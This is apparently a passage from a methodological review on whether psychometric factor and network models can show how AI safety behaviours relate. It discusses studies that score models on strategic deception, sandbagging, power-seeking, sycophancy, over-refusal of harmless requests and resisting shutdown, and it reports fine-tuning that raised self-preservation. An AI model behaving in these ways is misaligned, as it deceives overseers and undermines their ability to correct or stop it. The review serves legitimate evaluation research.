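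Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used one AI model, GPT-4.1, both to set the ideal bands and to identify the option chosen in each answer. Identifying a chosen option takes less judgment than grading a conversation. But if GPT-4.1 misplaced the bands for several propensities in a similar way, the errors could make those propensities appear related.

In Petrova and Burden's study, one judge graded all 37 behaviours. Its grades correlated at 0.84 with human grades, which leaves about 29% of the variance in its grades unexplained. If some of that variance reflects the style of particular AI models, it would affect all 37 scores, and adding more scenarios would not average it out. The negative correlations for self-preservation are some evidence against this explanation, because a judge that simply favoured certain models should have given them higher self-preservation scores too. A direct check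 would correlate human grades for one behaviour with the judge's grades for another, so that the judge's bias affected only one set of grades. People graded only 50 scenarios, little more than one per behaviour, which is too few for this check.

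## Are the traits linked to each other, or do they share a cause?

If the scores are sound and sycophantic AI models do tend to seek more power, one tendency may strengthen the other, as network theory holds for symptoms, or both may have a common cause, such as careless training. These explanations can imply exactly the same scores, and when they do, scoring more models on the same traits will not show which is right.

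### One set of answers, three explanations

The simplest case is a network of yes-or-no items in which every pair has an edge of the same weight. Each answer is coded as +1 or −1, and s is the total. With three items, s is 3 or −3 when all the answers agree and 1 or −1 when one differs. If no item is easier to endorse than another, the probability of a pattern is proportional to exp(s²/2), so patterns in which the answers agree are more common.

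Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, turn this network into a common factor with a formula that the mathematician Mark Kac applied to magnets. One version of it is

exp(s²/2) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(sθ − θ²/2) dθ.

The right-hand side averages over all values of a new variable, θ. It contains s but not s², and exp(sθ) splits into a separate factor for each item. Among respondents with the same θ, the answers to different items are therefore independent. This is the Rasch model described earlier. The formula also turns the Rasch model back into the network model, so an analyst who has only the answers can't tell whether the items influence each other or share a cause.

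The equivalence requires the trait to have a particular distribution across respondents. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) shows that the distribution is close to a bell curve when the edges are weak and has two peaks when they are very strong. The theory of latent traits allows two peaks, though a factor analyst might find them odd.

Kruis and Maris add a third explanation, selection. Items that are unrelated in the population can correlate in a sample if respondents with consistent answers are more likely to enter it. For example, an evaluator who chose AI models known for being very safe or very unsafe would find that good behaviours go together, even if those behaviours were unrelated among AI models in general.

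Most networks have unequal edges, and some edges are missing. Two traits can produce a missing edge, but one cannot, because the effects of a single common cause stay associated no matter which of its other effects are held constant. Epskamp and colleagues give the example of a chain of three items, with edges of 0.5 from the first to the second and from the second to the third. In the equivalent item response model, all three items depend on one trait, with strengths of 0.84, 1.19 and 0.84. The first and third also depend on a second trait, with strengths of 0.84 and −0.84. The two traits' contributions cancel for that pair (0.84 × 0.84 − 0.84 × 0.84 = 0), so the edge between them is missing. Every Ising model has an equivalent item response model, though it may need many traits.

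*Latent Variable Models and Networks* (van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2019) points out that a constraint with a clear meaning in one framework often loses it when translated into the other. A missing edge is a simple idea in a network, but the version with two traits can reproduce it only if two products are exactly equal. That is a reason to find the network more plausible in such a case, although both versions fit the data equally well.

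### What each side concludes

Network researchers think the equivalence supports explaining traits without hidden causes. For Epskamp and colleagues, a trait such as depression can simply be a cluster of connected nodes. Kruis and Maris think the equivalence also explains why factor models fit answers about depression well, even though these models implausibly assume that sleep problems don't affect a person's energy. A network of interacting symptoms could produce the same data.

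Factor analysts can accept the mathematics and keep their method. According to *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, the common cause is not part of the statistical model, but it gives a sensible reason to use one. Someone who believes that a single attribute lies behind all the answers can test this with a factor model, and a good fit justifies treating the total score as a measure of that attribute. However, a suitable network would also produce a good fit. A bad fit is more informative because it counts against the single attribute.

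Marsman and Rhemtulla mention critics who reject the choice between common causes and direct links, because both may be present in most situations. That seems likely for AI models too. Training could raise or lower many dispositions at once, while some dispositions also affect each other.

### Data that could separate them

Restricted versions of network and factor models are not equivalent, even though the general models are. If one factor explains all the correlations among three or more traits, each edge must have the same sign as the plain correlation between the same two traits, be weaker than it, and not be zero. A sparse network, in which most pairs have no edge, can break these rules. Van Bork and colleagues identify three predictions about plain and partial correlations on which the two kinds of model differ, and propose a test that compares how well each kind fits the data. The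 test cannot rule out a densely connected network or a model with several factors. It also needs enough data to distinguish a weak edge from a missing one.

Experiments offer stronger evidence. If a common factor produces both sycophancy and power-seeking, changing sycophancy alone should leave power-seeking unchanged, but if sycophancy directly affects power-seeking, power-seeking should change too. However, it is hard to change sycophancy alone. Training an AI model to flatter less may also alter the common factor, for instance by making the model more careful in general. Power-seeking would then change under either theory. So either theory could explain the spillovers that Hunter and colleagues measured, and any factors found among altered AI models.

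### Why a strong factor produces faint edges

Earlier examples used traits that all correlate equally. The general formula follows from the inverse of their correlation matrix. If p traits all correlate at r, every diagonal entry of the inverse is 1 + (p − 2)r and every other entry is −r, all divided by the same number. That number cancels in the formula for a partial correlation, so every edge is

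r / (1 + (p − 2)r).

The denominator grows with the number of traits. Each additional trait is another indicator of whatever they all share, so holding the other traits constant removes more of the association between any two traits.

Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours come fairly close to this case. Across their 24 AI models, 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the average was 0.54. The first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for only 7.8%. Strategic deception had the strongest correlation with the first component (its loading), at 0.96. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, had the weakest positive loading, at 0.23.

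Petrova and Burden argue that the factor is robust because several indicators converge on it, including a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978. Alpha is a standard measure of how consistently a set of scores vary together. But these indicators are not independent. An average correlation of 0.54 among 37 scores gives an alpha of about 0.98 whatever the scores measure, and if all the correlations were equal, the first component would account for 55% of the variance, so the three figures are largely the same finding.

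Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, −0.113. The scoring rubric gives 5 points to an AI model that supports keeping its own kill switch, so a negative loading means that AI models with better behaviour overall did slightly worse on shutdown. In one passage, Petrova and Burden interpret the result the opposite way, as less self-preserving behaviour in the better AI models. With 24 AI models, a correlation of −0.113 is well within sampling error of zero, so it supports neither reading. It is safer to conclude that self-preservation is the behaviour with no visible relation to the rest.

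At the average correlation of 0.54, the formula gives edges of about 0.03, so an 80% chance of detecting one would again take more than 10,000 independent AI models. With only 24 models, the chance of detecting the plain correlation is nearly the same. A table can therefore include enough models to show that behaviours go together but hundreds of times too few to show which of them are directly linked.

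The edges also barely depend on how strong the factor is. With 37 traits, a plain correlation of 0.1 between every pair gives edges of 0.022, and a correlation of 0.9 gives edges of 0.028. A group of AI models with a very weak general factor would therefore have almost the same network as a group with a very strong one.

The real correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.94, so some edges would be thicker. Suppose that one factor explained all of them and that its loadings were the published ones, which is a slight overestimate. The thickest edge, between strategic deception and preference falsification, would then be about 0.12, and detecting it would take more than 500 independent AI models. The edge between sandbagging and evaluation awareness would be about 0.001. The most central behaviours would be those with the highest loadings, so centrality would add nothing to the factor analysis.

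### One factor, two or three?

Other studies of safety scores found more than one factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one score for each of eight safety benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the 134 AI models, out of 192, that had complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They labelled the three factors as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

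Stricter AI models refused more of the harmful requests in two benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but also more of the harmless ones in a third, OR-Bench-Hard. OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores for answering, so its scores correlated negatively with the other two (between −0.67 and −0.77). Truthfulness was unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01), while contextual harm was moderately related to it (0.65). Some statistical criteria for choosing the number of factors gave two and others three, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as a firm result.

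*BenchMIRT* (Ai2, 2026) analysed the answers of 100 open-weight AI models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without using information about what each benchmark was for, it found two dimensions, safety and general reasoning. Most safety benchmarks followed the safety dimension, but BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and at almost zero with safety. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model can get it wrong by stereotyping old people or by losing track of who did what.

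A single benchmark can also contain several dimensions. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HarmBench alone, using 398 of its questions and 81 AI models. They compared statistical models by their error in predicting held-out answers. The best model with one trait had an error of 0.322, while a model with separate traits for direct requests, requests placed in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258. When they let the software find the traits, models with two to ten traits predicted about equally well, so the results rule out a single trait but don't show how many there are.

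| Study | AI models | Scores analysed | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 behaviours | 1 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 benchmarks | 3 (at least 2) |
| Ai2 | 100 | over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks | 2 |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | 398 questions from 1 benchmark | more than 1 |

Much of the disagreement comes from which measures each study analyzed. Ai2 found a reasoning dimension after including six reasoning benchmarks, and it warns that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a benchmark that penalizes needless refusals. Petrova and Burden's rubric gives the top score only to responses that are both appropriate and helpful, so an AI model that refuses everything should not do well on it. Each score then combines strictness and helpfulness, so a factor analysis can't detect the trade-off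 between them. The same AI models could show one factor under that rubric and two under separate tests of harmful and harmless requests.

The direction of scoring also determines whether one reports a "positive manifold" like that of human intelligence, though it doesn't change the number of factors. The raw scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard had an average correlation of −0.18. After Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score on all three meant more refusals, the average was 0.78. If models that behave well on one test tend to behave badly on another, the factor that connects the tests is not general alignment.

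Small samples make an analysis more likely to find a single factor. In a table of pure noise with 24 rows and 37 columns, the first component can account for 14% of the variance by chance. A real second factor that accounted for 10% would be hard to distinguish from noise in Petrova and Burden's data, so their result is good evidence of one large factor but only weak evidence against others.

### Where a general factor could come from

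Even a well-replicated general factor could reflect general capability rather than "alignment". A more capable AI model may be better at seeing through a manipulative user, noticing that a request is harmful, or working out what the grader rewards. Petrova and Burden report that Ren and colleagues found strong correlations between many safety benchmarks and capability. Ren and colleagues called the resulting risk "safetywashing", in which developers present gains in capability as progress in safety. The correlation can also be negative. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge and counts ignorance as the safe answer, and in Ai2's data its scores correlated at −0.89 with reasoning.

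If capability were the whole explanation, behaviours should correlate little among equally capable AI models. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between their general factor and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They conclude that capability explains about half of the variance in the factor. But only 19 of the AI models had a score on the index, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, and capability could explain between 16% and 78% of the variance.

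By a rough calculation, holding capability constant would lower the average correlation among the 37 behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.36. This assumes that all the behaviours are equally related to the factor and that capability is related to them only through it. Some of the remaining correlation could still be due to capability that the index doesn't capture. The ranking also doesn't always follow capability. Mistral's Large 3 came last of the 24 AI models, with 2.92 points out of 5, behind the company's Small 3.2 (3.05) and Medium 3.1 (3.16).

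The traits may also correlate because of differences between developers. A company that invests in safety probably trains its AI models for honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation together, while one that invests little probably neglects all three. The behaviours would then correlate across AI models even if no internal mechanism connected them. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility, and their scores fit it well. Anthropic's three AI models ranked first, second and fourth, and Mistral's three ranked last. Differences between the nine developers account for 85% of the variance in overall alignment, as calculated from the published scores, whereas assigning the developers' names at random would give about 35% on average.

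If this explanation is right, the factor should weaken among AI models from one developer, and behaviours nobody trains for should not correlate with it. Developers with different priorities should also have different profiles. The category averages show signs of this. OpenAI's AI models did best on robustness (4.43) and worst on honesty (3.90), while Anthropic's did worst on robustness (3.92). With three or four AI models per developer, these differences are only suggestive.

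Stewart and colleagues looked for such differences in HarmBench. They compared AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had the same estimated tendency to refuse, and found some questions that one company's AI models still passed more often. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched the AI models on their tendency to refuse the same kind of request instead of on refusal overall. This fits the companies having trained for different kinds of harm, but it could also result from forcing several traits into one score.

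A bias in the one judge that graded all 37 behaviours may also produce part of the factor. Psychologists call this bias a halo effect when a rater's general impression of someone influences every separate rating. Petrova and Burden's judge agreed well with people about how good a response was, but much less about why. The failures it identified matched those identified by most human raters at only 0.11, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. Such a judge may be grading its overall impression. On a sample of about 450 responses, rankings by AI judges from OpenAI and Google had correlations of 0.77 and 0.72 with the main judge's, but all three judges could share a halo effect.

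Scoring could also explain why some of the factors are separate in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who scored each benchmark by the method its creators prescribe. The four benchmarks in the refusal-strictness factor all use a language model as judge. The two in the contextual-harm factor search the response for particular strings of text. The two in the truthfulness factor use a classifier and a measure of similarity to reference answers. The three factors therefore match the scoring methods as closely as they match the benchmarks' content. For refusal strictness, content is the better explanation, because a lenient judge alone would not make AI models that refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones. Content explains the contextual-harm factor less convincingly, because that factor combines a benchmark of health questions with AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests that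 one would expect to be grouped with HarmBench.

If shared scoring inflates the correlations between behaviours, those correlations should fall when different judges or methods score different behaviours. Researchers could test this on existing conversations by having one judge regrade them for half of the behaviours and another judge regrade them for the rest.

The remaining possibility, suggested by Petrova and Burden's comparison with general intelligence, is that each AI model has a single disposition that affects how it behaves in all these situations. This explanation makes the boldest predictions. The factor should remain after controlling for capability, developer and judge. It should also predict behaviour in situations that no developer has trained for, and training on one behaviour should improve others. Petrova and Burden suggest that such transfer may occur, but this doesn't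 follow from their correlations. Neither a halo effect nor a developer's habit of training everything at once gives any reason to expect transfer. Direct causal links between dispositions would also produce it, but if some dispositions aren't directly linked, training one should affect those closely connected to it more than distant ones.

At present the developer explanation has the most support, with capability as a partial cause. The two are hard to separate because the companies with the highest alignment scores also build some of the most capable AI models. Petrova and Burden have published their scores for individual scenarios, so others can check whether the 37 behaviours still correlate after subtracting each developer's average. The subtraction would leave 15 independent differences between AI models, which is enough to notice if a correlation of 0.54 fell to zero but too few to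 measure any correlation that remained.

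## Can a network show which trait influences which?

Suppose that an edge between sycophancy and power-seeking replicates in new AI models and no common factor explains it. A developer would still want to know whether training against one trait would change the other. The edge has no direction, and researchers can infer one only by making assumptions that go beyond the scores.

### What a missing edge can rule out

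The causal reading is easiest to defend for edges that are missing. Assume that the table includes every variable that affects two or more of the others, and that no variable affects itself through a loop. Assume also that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus some independent noise with a variance of 1. For two variables X and Y, the entry in K (the inverse covariance matrix that gives the partial correlations) is then

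K_XY = −b + Σ (c × d).

Here b is the direct effect of one variable on the other. The sum runs over every variable that X and Y both affect directly, where c is X's effect on that variable and d is Y's. An edge and its entry in K have opposite signs, so a positive direct effect contributes to a positive edge. If neither X nor Y directly affects the other, and there is no variable that both affect directly, the entry is zero and there is no edge.

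Under these assumptions, a missing edge means that neither variable directly affects the other, unless the two terms in the formula happen to cancel. So if no edge connected sycophancy and power-seeking, researchers could stop looking for a direct mechanism between them.

If a network has no edge between two traits, a developer still might not be able to change one without changing the other. For example, sycophancy might make AI models more dishonest, and dishonesty might make them seek more power. Sycophancy and power-seeking would then have no edge between them, because controlling for dishonesty removes their association. But training against sycophancy would still reduce power-seeking.

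### Two causes of one effect

Edges that are present are harder to interpret. Let X and Y be two unrelated variables, each with a variance of 1, and let Z = X + Y + noise, where the noise also has a variance of 1. X and Y have a correlation of zero, and each correlates with Z at 1/√3, or about 0.58. The partial correlation between X and Y, with Z held constant, is

(0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5.

Among cases with the same Z, those with a high X tend to have a low Y, because otherwise their Z would be higher. The network therefore has a strong negative edge between X and Y, even though they are unrelated.

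For AI models, Z might be how often a model endorses a user's bad business plan. It might do so because it flatters the user (X) or because it is too optimistic about business (Y). A researcher who put all three traits in one network could conclude that flattery suppresses optimism. The edge between flattery and optimism would disappear if the researcher left Z out of the network.

This makes it hard to decide which columns to include. In the coffee and cancer example, the table needed a column for smoking because smoking was a common cause of the other two. Here an extra column does harm because it measures a common effect. Evaluators choose which dispositions to measure by how much they matter for safety, and some of those dispositions are probably effects of others.

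A common effect of two traits can also hide a direct effect of one on the other. Suppose X also raises Y by one unit for each unit of X. Then b and c × d are both 1, so K_XY is zero and the edge disappears. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near cancellation is almost as misleading. With a direct effect of 0.8, the edge is −0.09, which has the wrong sign and is about the size of one standard error in a table of 192 AI models.

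### Missing columns and loops

The assumption that the table includes every common cause rarely holds. Borsboom and colleagues warn that leaving out a common cause can strengthen the edges among its effects. In a map of AI dispositions, the likeliest common causes are training data, reward schemes and the priorities of developers, and a network of only dispositions leaves them all out. Researchers could add the developer to the table, but nine developers would require eight extra columns, which is a lot for 24 AI models. Many details of training are also not public.

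The assumption that there are no loops conflicts with network theory itself, which explains lasting depression by symptoms that keep each other going. Loops can make an edge understate or overstate the direct effects between two symptoms. Suppose that fatigue makes people rest, with an effect of 0.5, and that rest reduces fatigue, with an effect of −0.5. If fatigue and rest have the same amount of noise, the two effects cancel, leaving no correlation or edge between them, although each directly affects the other. If both effects were +0.5, the edge would be 0.8, the same as for a one-way effect of 1.33.

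AI development may contain a loop of the first kind. Developers test their AI models during training and correct the faults they find, so a model found to be sycophantic gets more training against sycophancy, which makes it less sycophantic. In a table that recorded the amount of corrective training, that amount and sycophancy could look unrelated even if the training worked well.

### One network, several causal diagrams

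Even if all the assumptions hold, a network usually fits more than one causal diagram. *The Challenge of Generating Causal Hypotheses Using Network Models* (Ryan, Bringmann and Schuurman, 2022) describes a network's equivalence class, which is the whole set of causal diagrams that fit it.

Three variables can be arranged in 25 possible diagrams without loops. If the network has all three edges, nine of the 25 could have produced it. In six of those, one variable in every pair directly affects the other, and in the other three, two unrelated variables affect the third. If the network has only two edges, three diagrams could have produced it.

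The chain described earlier, with correlations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, is a network with two edges. The table shows its three possible diagrams and the effect of raising each trait by one standard deviation.

| Causal diagram | Raise sycophancy | Raise dishonesty | Raise power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy → dishonesty → power-seeking | dishonesty +0.5, power-seeking +0.25 | power-seeking +0.5 | no effect |
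| Sycophancy ← dishonesty → power-seeking | no effect | sycophancy +0.5, power-seeking +0.5 | no effect |
| Sycophancy ← dishonesty ← power-seeking | no effect | sycophancy +0.5 | dishonesty +0.5, sycophancy +0.25 |

All three diagrams imply the same correlations, so testing more AI models would not help us choose between them. The choice matters to a developer because training against sycophancy would reduce the other two traits under the first diagram but not affect them under the second or third.

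Ryan and colleagues also address the common misconception that a network is a causal skeleton, which is a causal diagram without its arrowheads. In the example of two causes with one effect, the skeleton has two edges, but the network has a third between the causes.

Most of the causal information in a network therefore comes from its missing edges. A network of AI dispositions may have few missing edges, given the broad factor that Petrova and Burden found. Confirming that an edge is missing would also take far more AI models than the 24 they tested.

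Researchers can learn more from the same table by also looking at the plain correlations. In the example with Z, the correlation between X and Y is zero before controlling for Z and −0.5 afterwards. If Z were a common cause of X and Y, or a link in a chain between them, X and Y would be correlated before controlling for Z and uncorrelated afterwards. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* explains that algorithms use this difference to work out the direction of effects. A network diagram omits the difference because it shows only the association after controlling. Borsboom and colleagues accept that such algorithms may identify the right causal diagram in certain cases. However, the simpler ones assume that no common cause is missing, and all of them have to judge which correlations are zero, which is difficult with 24 AI models.

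### Who gets into the sample

Controlling for a common effect can create a false edge, and so can selecting respondents by it. Statisticians call the selection problem Berkson's bias, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in 1946. Clinical studies are prone to it because they often admit only patients whose total symptom score exceeds a cutoff. A patient who sleeps well must then have more of some other symptom to exceed the cutoff.

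Suppose ten symptoms are unrelated, and a study admits only the half of the population with the higher total scores. Any two symptoms will then correlate at about −0.07 among the patients. The partial correlations will be about twice as large, at −0.15, because controlling for the other eight symptoms strengthens the trade-off between the remaining two.

Real symptoms are positively related, so selection mostly weakens or hides the edges between them. De Ron, Fried and Epskamp (2019), in *Psychological networks in clinical populations*, measured this effect by simulation. They generated data from a network of depression symptoms based on 2,807 patients and kept only the simulated people whose total score was above a cutoff. The higher the cutoff, the worse the standard methods recovered the original network, because selection had added negative connections between symptoms. This happened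 with both the Gaussian graphical model and the Ising model.

Whether this is an error depends on the research question. *The Sum of All Fears* (Haslbeck, Ryan and Dablander, 2022) shows that there is no bias if the question is about the group that the total score defines. Bias usually arises when researchers use that group to learn about the general population or about direct causal relations.

AI models go through a similar selection before outsiders can test them. A developer may train several candidates and release only those that are safe and useful enough. Suppose safety and usefulness correlate at 0.5 among all candidates, and the developer adds the two scores and releases the half with the highest totals. Among the released models, the correlation falls to 0.04. If the developer releases only the top tenth, it becomes −0.33. Outside researchers would then find a trade-off between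 safety and usefulness, even though the two tend to increase together among all candidates.

This conclusion is inferred from the arithmetic of selection, and it depends on how developers choose which candidates to release. If they set a separate minimum for each quality, at the average of all candidates, the correlation of 0.5 falls only to 0.27. Separate minimums can weaken a positive correlation between two normally distributed scores but can't reverse it. For it to reverse, developers must accept somewhat less safety in exchange for much more usefulness, or somewhat less usefulness for much more safety. Real decisions probably involve both kinds of rule. Measuring the distortion would require scores for unreleased candidates, which only the developers have.

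The safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed show a trade-off of this kind, since AI models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. Selection could have strengthened it, because developers have little reason to release a model that refuses few harmful requests and many harmless ones. But a general tendency to refuse would produce the same trade-off without selection and is the simpler explanation.

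Haslbeck and colleagues' distinction applies here too. An evaluator can use the correlations among released AI models as they are to predict such models' behaviour from a quick test, but a developer can't use them to predict what a change in training would do to the next candidate.

*Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum-score* addresses one version of the problem by proposing a way to estimate the Ising model of a full population from a group selected by total score. The method would be difficult to apply to AI models, because developers don't decide whether to release a model by applying a known cutoff to the sum of the columns in the table.

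### Treating the most central symptom

The causal reading's greatest practical appeal was the idea that therapists should treat the most central symptom. *Mental disorders as networks of problems* gives the reasoning. A symptom with many connections may cause the symptoms it is connected to, so a person who develops it is more likely to develop others than someone who develops a peripheral symptom. Treating the central symptom should then help with the rest.

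This argument fails in two of the three diagrams in the table above. Dishonesty is the most central trait in all three, but it is the best target only in the second. Changing sycophancy has the largest total effect on the other traits in the first diagram, and changing power-seeking does in the third.

The example of X, Y and Z is a bigger problem for centrality, because the most central node, Z, affects nothing. Z has edges of 0.71 to both X and Y, which give it a strength of 1.41, compared with 1.21 for each of the others. Psychologists also use expected influence, a version of strength that keeps the signs of the edges when adding them up. By that measure, Z scores 1.41 and the others score 0.21 each.

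*Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference* (Dablander and Hinne, 2019) examined the question more generally, using causal diagrams without loops. Several centrality measures correlated only weakly with how much causal influence a node had. The exception was eigenvector centrality, which gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores too. Even eigenvector centrality ranks Z first in the example above, so a measure that does well across many diagrams can still be wrong about a particular one.

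Marsman and Rhemtulla list several other critics of interpreting edges and centrality causally, including Bringmann, Hallquist, Rodebaugh and their colleagues. Borsboom and colleagues report the objection that centrality should not be interpreted as causal influence at all, because the usual networks do not specify how anything flows or changes over time. In a social network, information or disease can pass from person to person, but it's less clear what passes along a partial correlation between insomnia and guilt.

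Another objection is that centrality ignores how much each node matters in practice. *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks* points out that centrality measures treat all nodes as interchangeable, although suicidality and insomnia have very different clinical meanings. A therapist would not delay treating suicidal thoughts because they had few edges. AI dispositions differ at least as much, and no sensible developer would work on verbosity before willingness to help with a cyberattack just because verbosity was more central.

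Researchers can follow patients through therapy and check whether change in the central symptoms goes along with change in the rest, but a central symptom can pass this test without causing anything. Suppose that therapy changes X, Y and the noise in Z independently, with equal variance across patients. The change in Z will then correlate at 0.82 with the total change in X and Y, because Z responds to both, while the change in X will correlate at only 0.41 with the total change in Y and Z. A convincing test would be to treat the central symptom in one randomly chosen group and a peripheral symptom in another, and compare how much the remaining symptoms improve.

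Applied researchers have responded to these criticisms differently. *Gender differences in symptom interactions between problematic smartphone use and social anxiety* identified fear of negative evaluation as the only symptom bridging the two problems in adolescents, and suggested that an intervention against it might separate them. The study's centrality scores were very stable (a CS coefficient of 0.75), but this means only that the ranking hardly changes when some respondents are left out. A symptom that is caused by the others could rank just as stably. *Exploring the associations of physical activity, social anxiety, perceived stress* found a similar bridge, fear of social interaction, among Chinese college students. It drew the more defensible conclusion that the result is a property of the sample and does not by itself establish clinical importance.

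New centrality measures may do better, but there are many to choose from. *The Differential Role of Central and Bridge Symptoms in Deactivating Psychopathological Networks* recommends examining alternatives, though not at random, because evidence from other fields suggests that a network's weak points depend on the kind of network. Choosing the right measure would therefore require some knowledge of how the symptoms affect each other, which is what researchers had hoped to learn from centrality.

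### Hypotheses to test

Defenders of networks now mostly agree with critics about what networks can show. In their 2021 review, Borsboom and colleagues wrote that a network does not justify direct causal inference, because an edge can come from a direct effect, a loop, an unobserved common cause or a common effect. They instead defend using networks to suggest hypotheses.

In one of their examples, 80 students at Leiden University reported their mood and social contacts on their phones four times a day for two weeks, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Within the same few hours, meeting people in person was connected to worry only through loneliness. This could mean that company makes students less lonely and therefore less worried, or that worried students feel lonely and then avoid company. Repeated measurements can help to decide between these explanations, because causes come before their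 effects. Students who had trouble relaxing tended to socialise more online afterwards, which in turn predicted more trouble relaxing.

Borsboom and colleagues also considered how a therapist might use such a result. Reducing online contact might help for a while, but if difficulty relaxing drives students online, the problem could return when the treatment ends. They suggested that targeting the connection itself might be better, for instance by helping students find something else to do when they can't relax. This option would not follow from a theory in which one hidden disease causes all the symptoms. The proposal is a good example of a hypothesis the network approach can contribute, although the data do not show that the treatment would work.

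The review led to another exchange. Neal, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Critiques of network analysis of multivariate data in psychological science*, wrote that it had "omitted or glossed over core critiques". The group of nine included Forbes, Steinley and other critics from the 2017 dispute. They objected to using networks where other methods would suit the question better, and to drawing conclusions before results had replicated. They also criticised the misuse of centrality and causal claims about individuals based on differences between people.

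In *Reply to 'Critiques of network analysis of multivariate data in psychological science'*, Borsboom, Deserno and colleagues (2022) quoted passages from their review that had already made these points. They were right about this, since the review plainly warns against causal readings of edges and centrality. They said they had deliberately left out some critical papers because those papers contained errors or used faulty methods. They also agreed with most of the critics' recommendations and with several of their criticisms of centrality.

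They only partly agreed that researchers should avoid strong causal claims about individuals when their data compare different people. As a counterexample, they noted that the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer came largely from such comparisons. That is fair, but smoking researchers also knew that the smoking came before the cancer and that heavier smokers had a higher risk. A table of traits measured once doesn't show which trait came first.

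By 2022, the two sides mostly agreed on what a network can prove. The remaining question is how good the hypotheses drawn from it are. A missing edge can be a good source of hypotheses because, under the stated assumptions, it rules out some causal diagrams. Most centrality measures track causal influence only weakly, so they are a poor source.

If a future study finds that dishonesty is the most central AI disposition, this will mean that dishonesty has the largest total edge weight among the dispositions measured, in the AI models sampled. Adding or removing a few dispositions could make a different one most central. Dishonesty might cause the others, result from them, or be the best indicator of how carefully a developer trains its AI models. A developer choosing what to train against would need to know which of these is true, and could find out more directly by altering dishonesty in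 one AI model and measuring what else changes.

Centrality is also the wrong guide for an evaluator who can run only one test and wants it to predict as much as possible. Each edge shows what one disposition adds to the prediction of another when the scores on all the rest are known, and this evaluator doesn't have those scores. In the earlier example of ten equally correlated traits, every edge was faint, but a test of any one trait would correlate at 0.5 with each of the others. The evaluator should therefore choose the test by its plain correlations with the other dispositions. Borsboom and colleagues give similar advice to researchers who only want to describe which traits go together.

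## What happens to other traits when one trait of an AI model is changed?

AI researchers can copy a model, change one trait in the copy and see what happens to its other traits. Psychologists can't do this with a patient, for example to see how greater anxiety affects sleep. Hunter and colleagues did 240 such runs, each altering one of the 24 traits in their study, in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before the training that turned it into an assistant) or the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

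### One cell of the table

One cell of their spillover table gives the effect of claiming sentience on self-preservation. To measure it, they first asked the original AI model at least 100 test questions about self-preservation. Another AI model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged whether each answer revealed anything about the trait and, if so, scored it from 0 to 100. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of the original model on 50 answers in which an assistant claims to be sentient. They asked the copy the same questions, and GPT-5.6-luna judged its answers too.

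The spillover is the difference between the two average scores, after two adjustments. First, the researchers converted the scores to log-odds, so that changes near the ends of the scale count for more. A rise from 5 to 10 counts about three and a half times as much as a rise from 50 to 55. Second, they divided the difference by the standard deviation of scores on single questions across the original AI model and all its altered copies. For this cell, the spillover averaged +1.10 across the three AI models, so self-preservation rose by slightly more than one standard deviation.

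In a typical run, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target trait. The researchers excluded 24 runs that failed to raise their target. Fine-tuning for agreeableness, care for the user and care for animals failed in both Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron, perhaps because assistants already score high on these traits. The fine-tuning tables therefore can't show how other traits change when a developer makes an already kind assistant kinder.

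### The method matters as much as the trait

Hunter and colleagues tried to predict the fine-tuning spillovers in several ways. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the measured values.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for the same trait in the other AI models | 0.71 |
| An instruction to show the same trait, in the same AI model | 0.58 |
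| The average effect of fine-tuning for any other trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait, in the same AI model | 0.42 |
| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 without a set theory | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Trait correlations in people | 0.32 |
| Forecast by the AI model itself | 0.24 |
| The effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The 0.71 gives some hope that dispositions can be mapped once and the map reused. But all three AI models learned from the same 50 examples per trait, and two are versions of the same system. A stricter replication would use new examples and unrelated AI models.

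The 0.42 is harder to reconcile with a single map. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning can both make an AI model more sycophantic, but they change its other traits in rather different ways. The effect of sycophancy on power-seeking may therefore vary with how the model became sycophantic.

One likely reason is that example answers show more than the intended trait. An answer that demonstrates cooperation also has a tone, a length and an attitude to the user, and fine-tuning teaches all of them. Under reinforcement learning, the AI model generates its own answers, and the judge rewards only the target trait. The researchers tried to limit the problem by scoring every example on the other traits and rewriting those that differed on several. They still say that their examples never isolate one trait cleanly.

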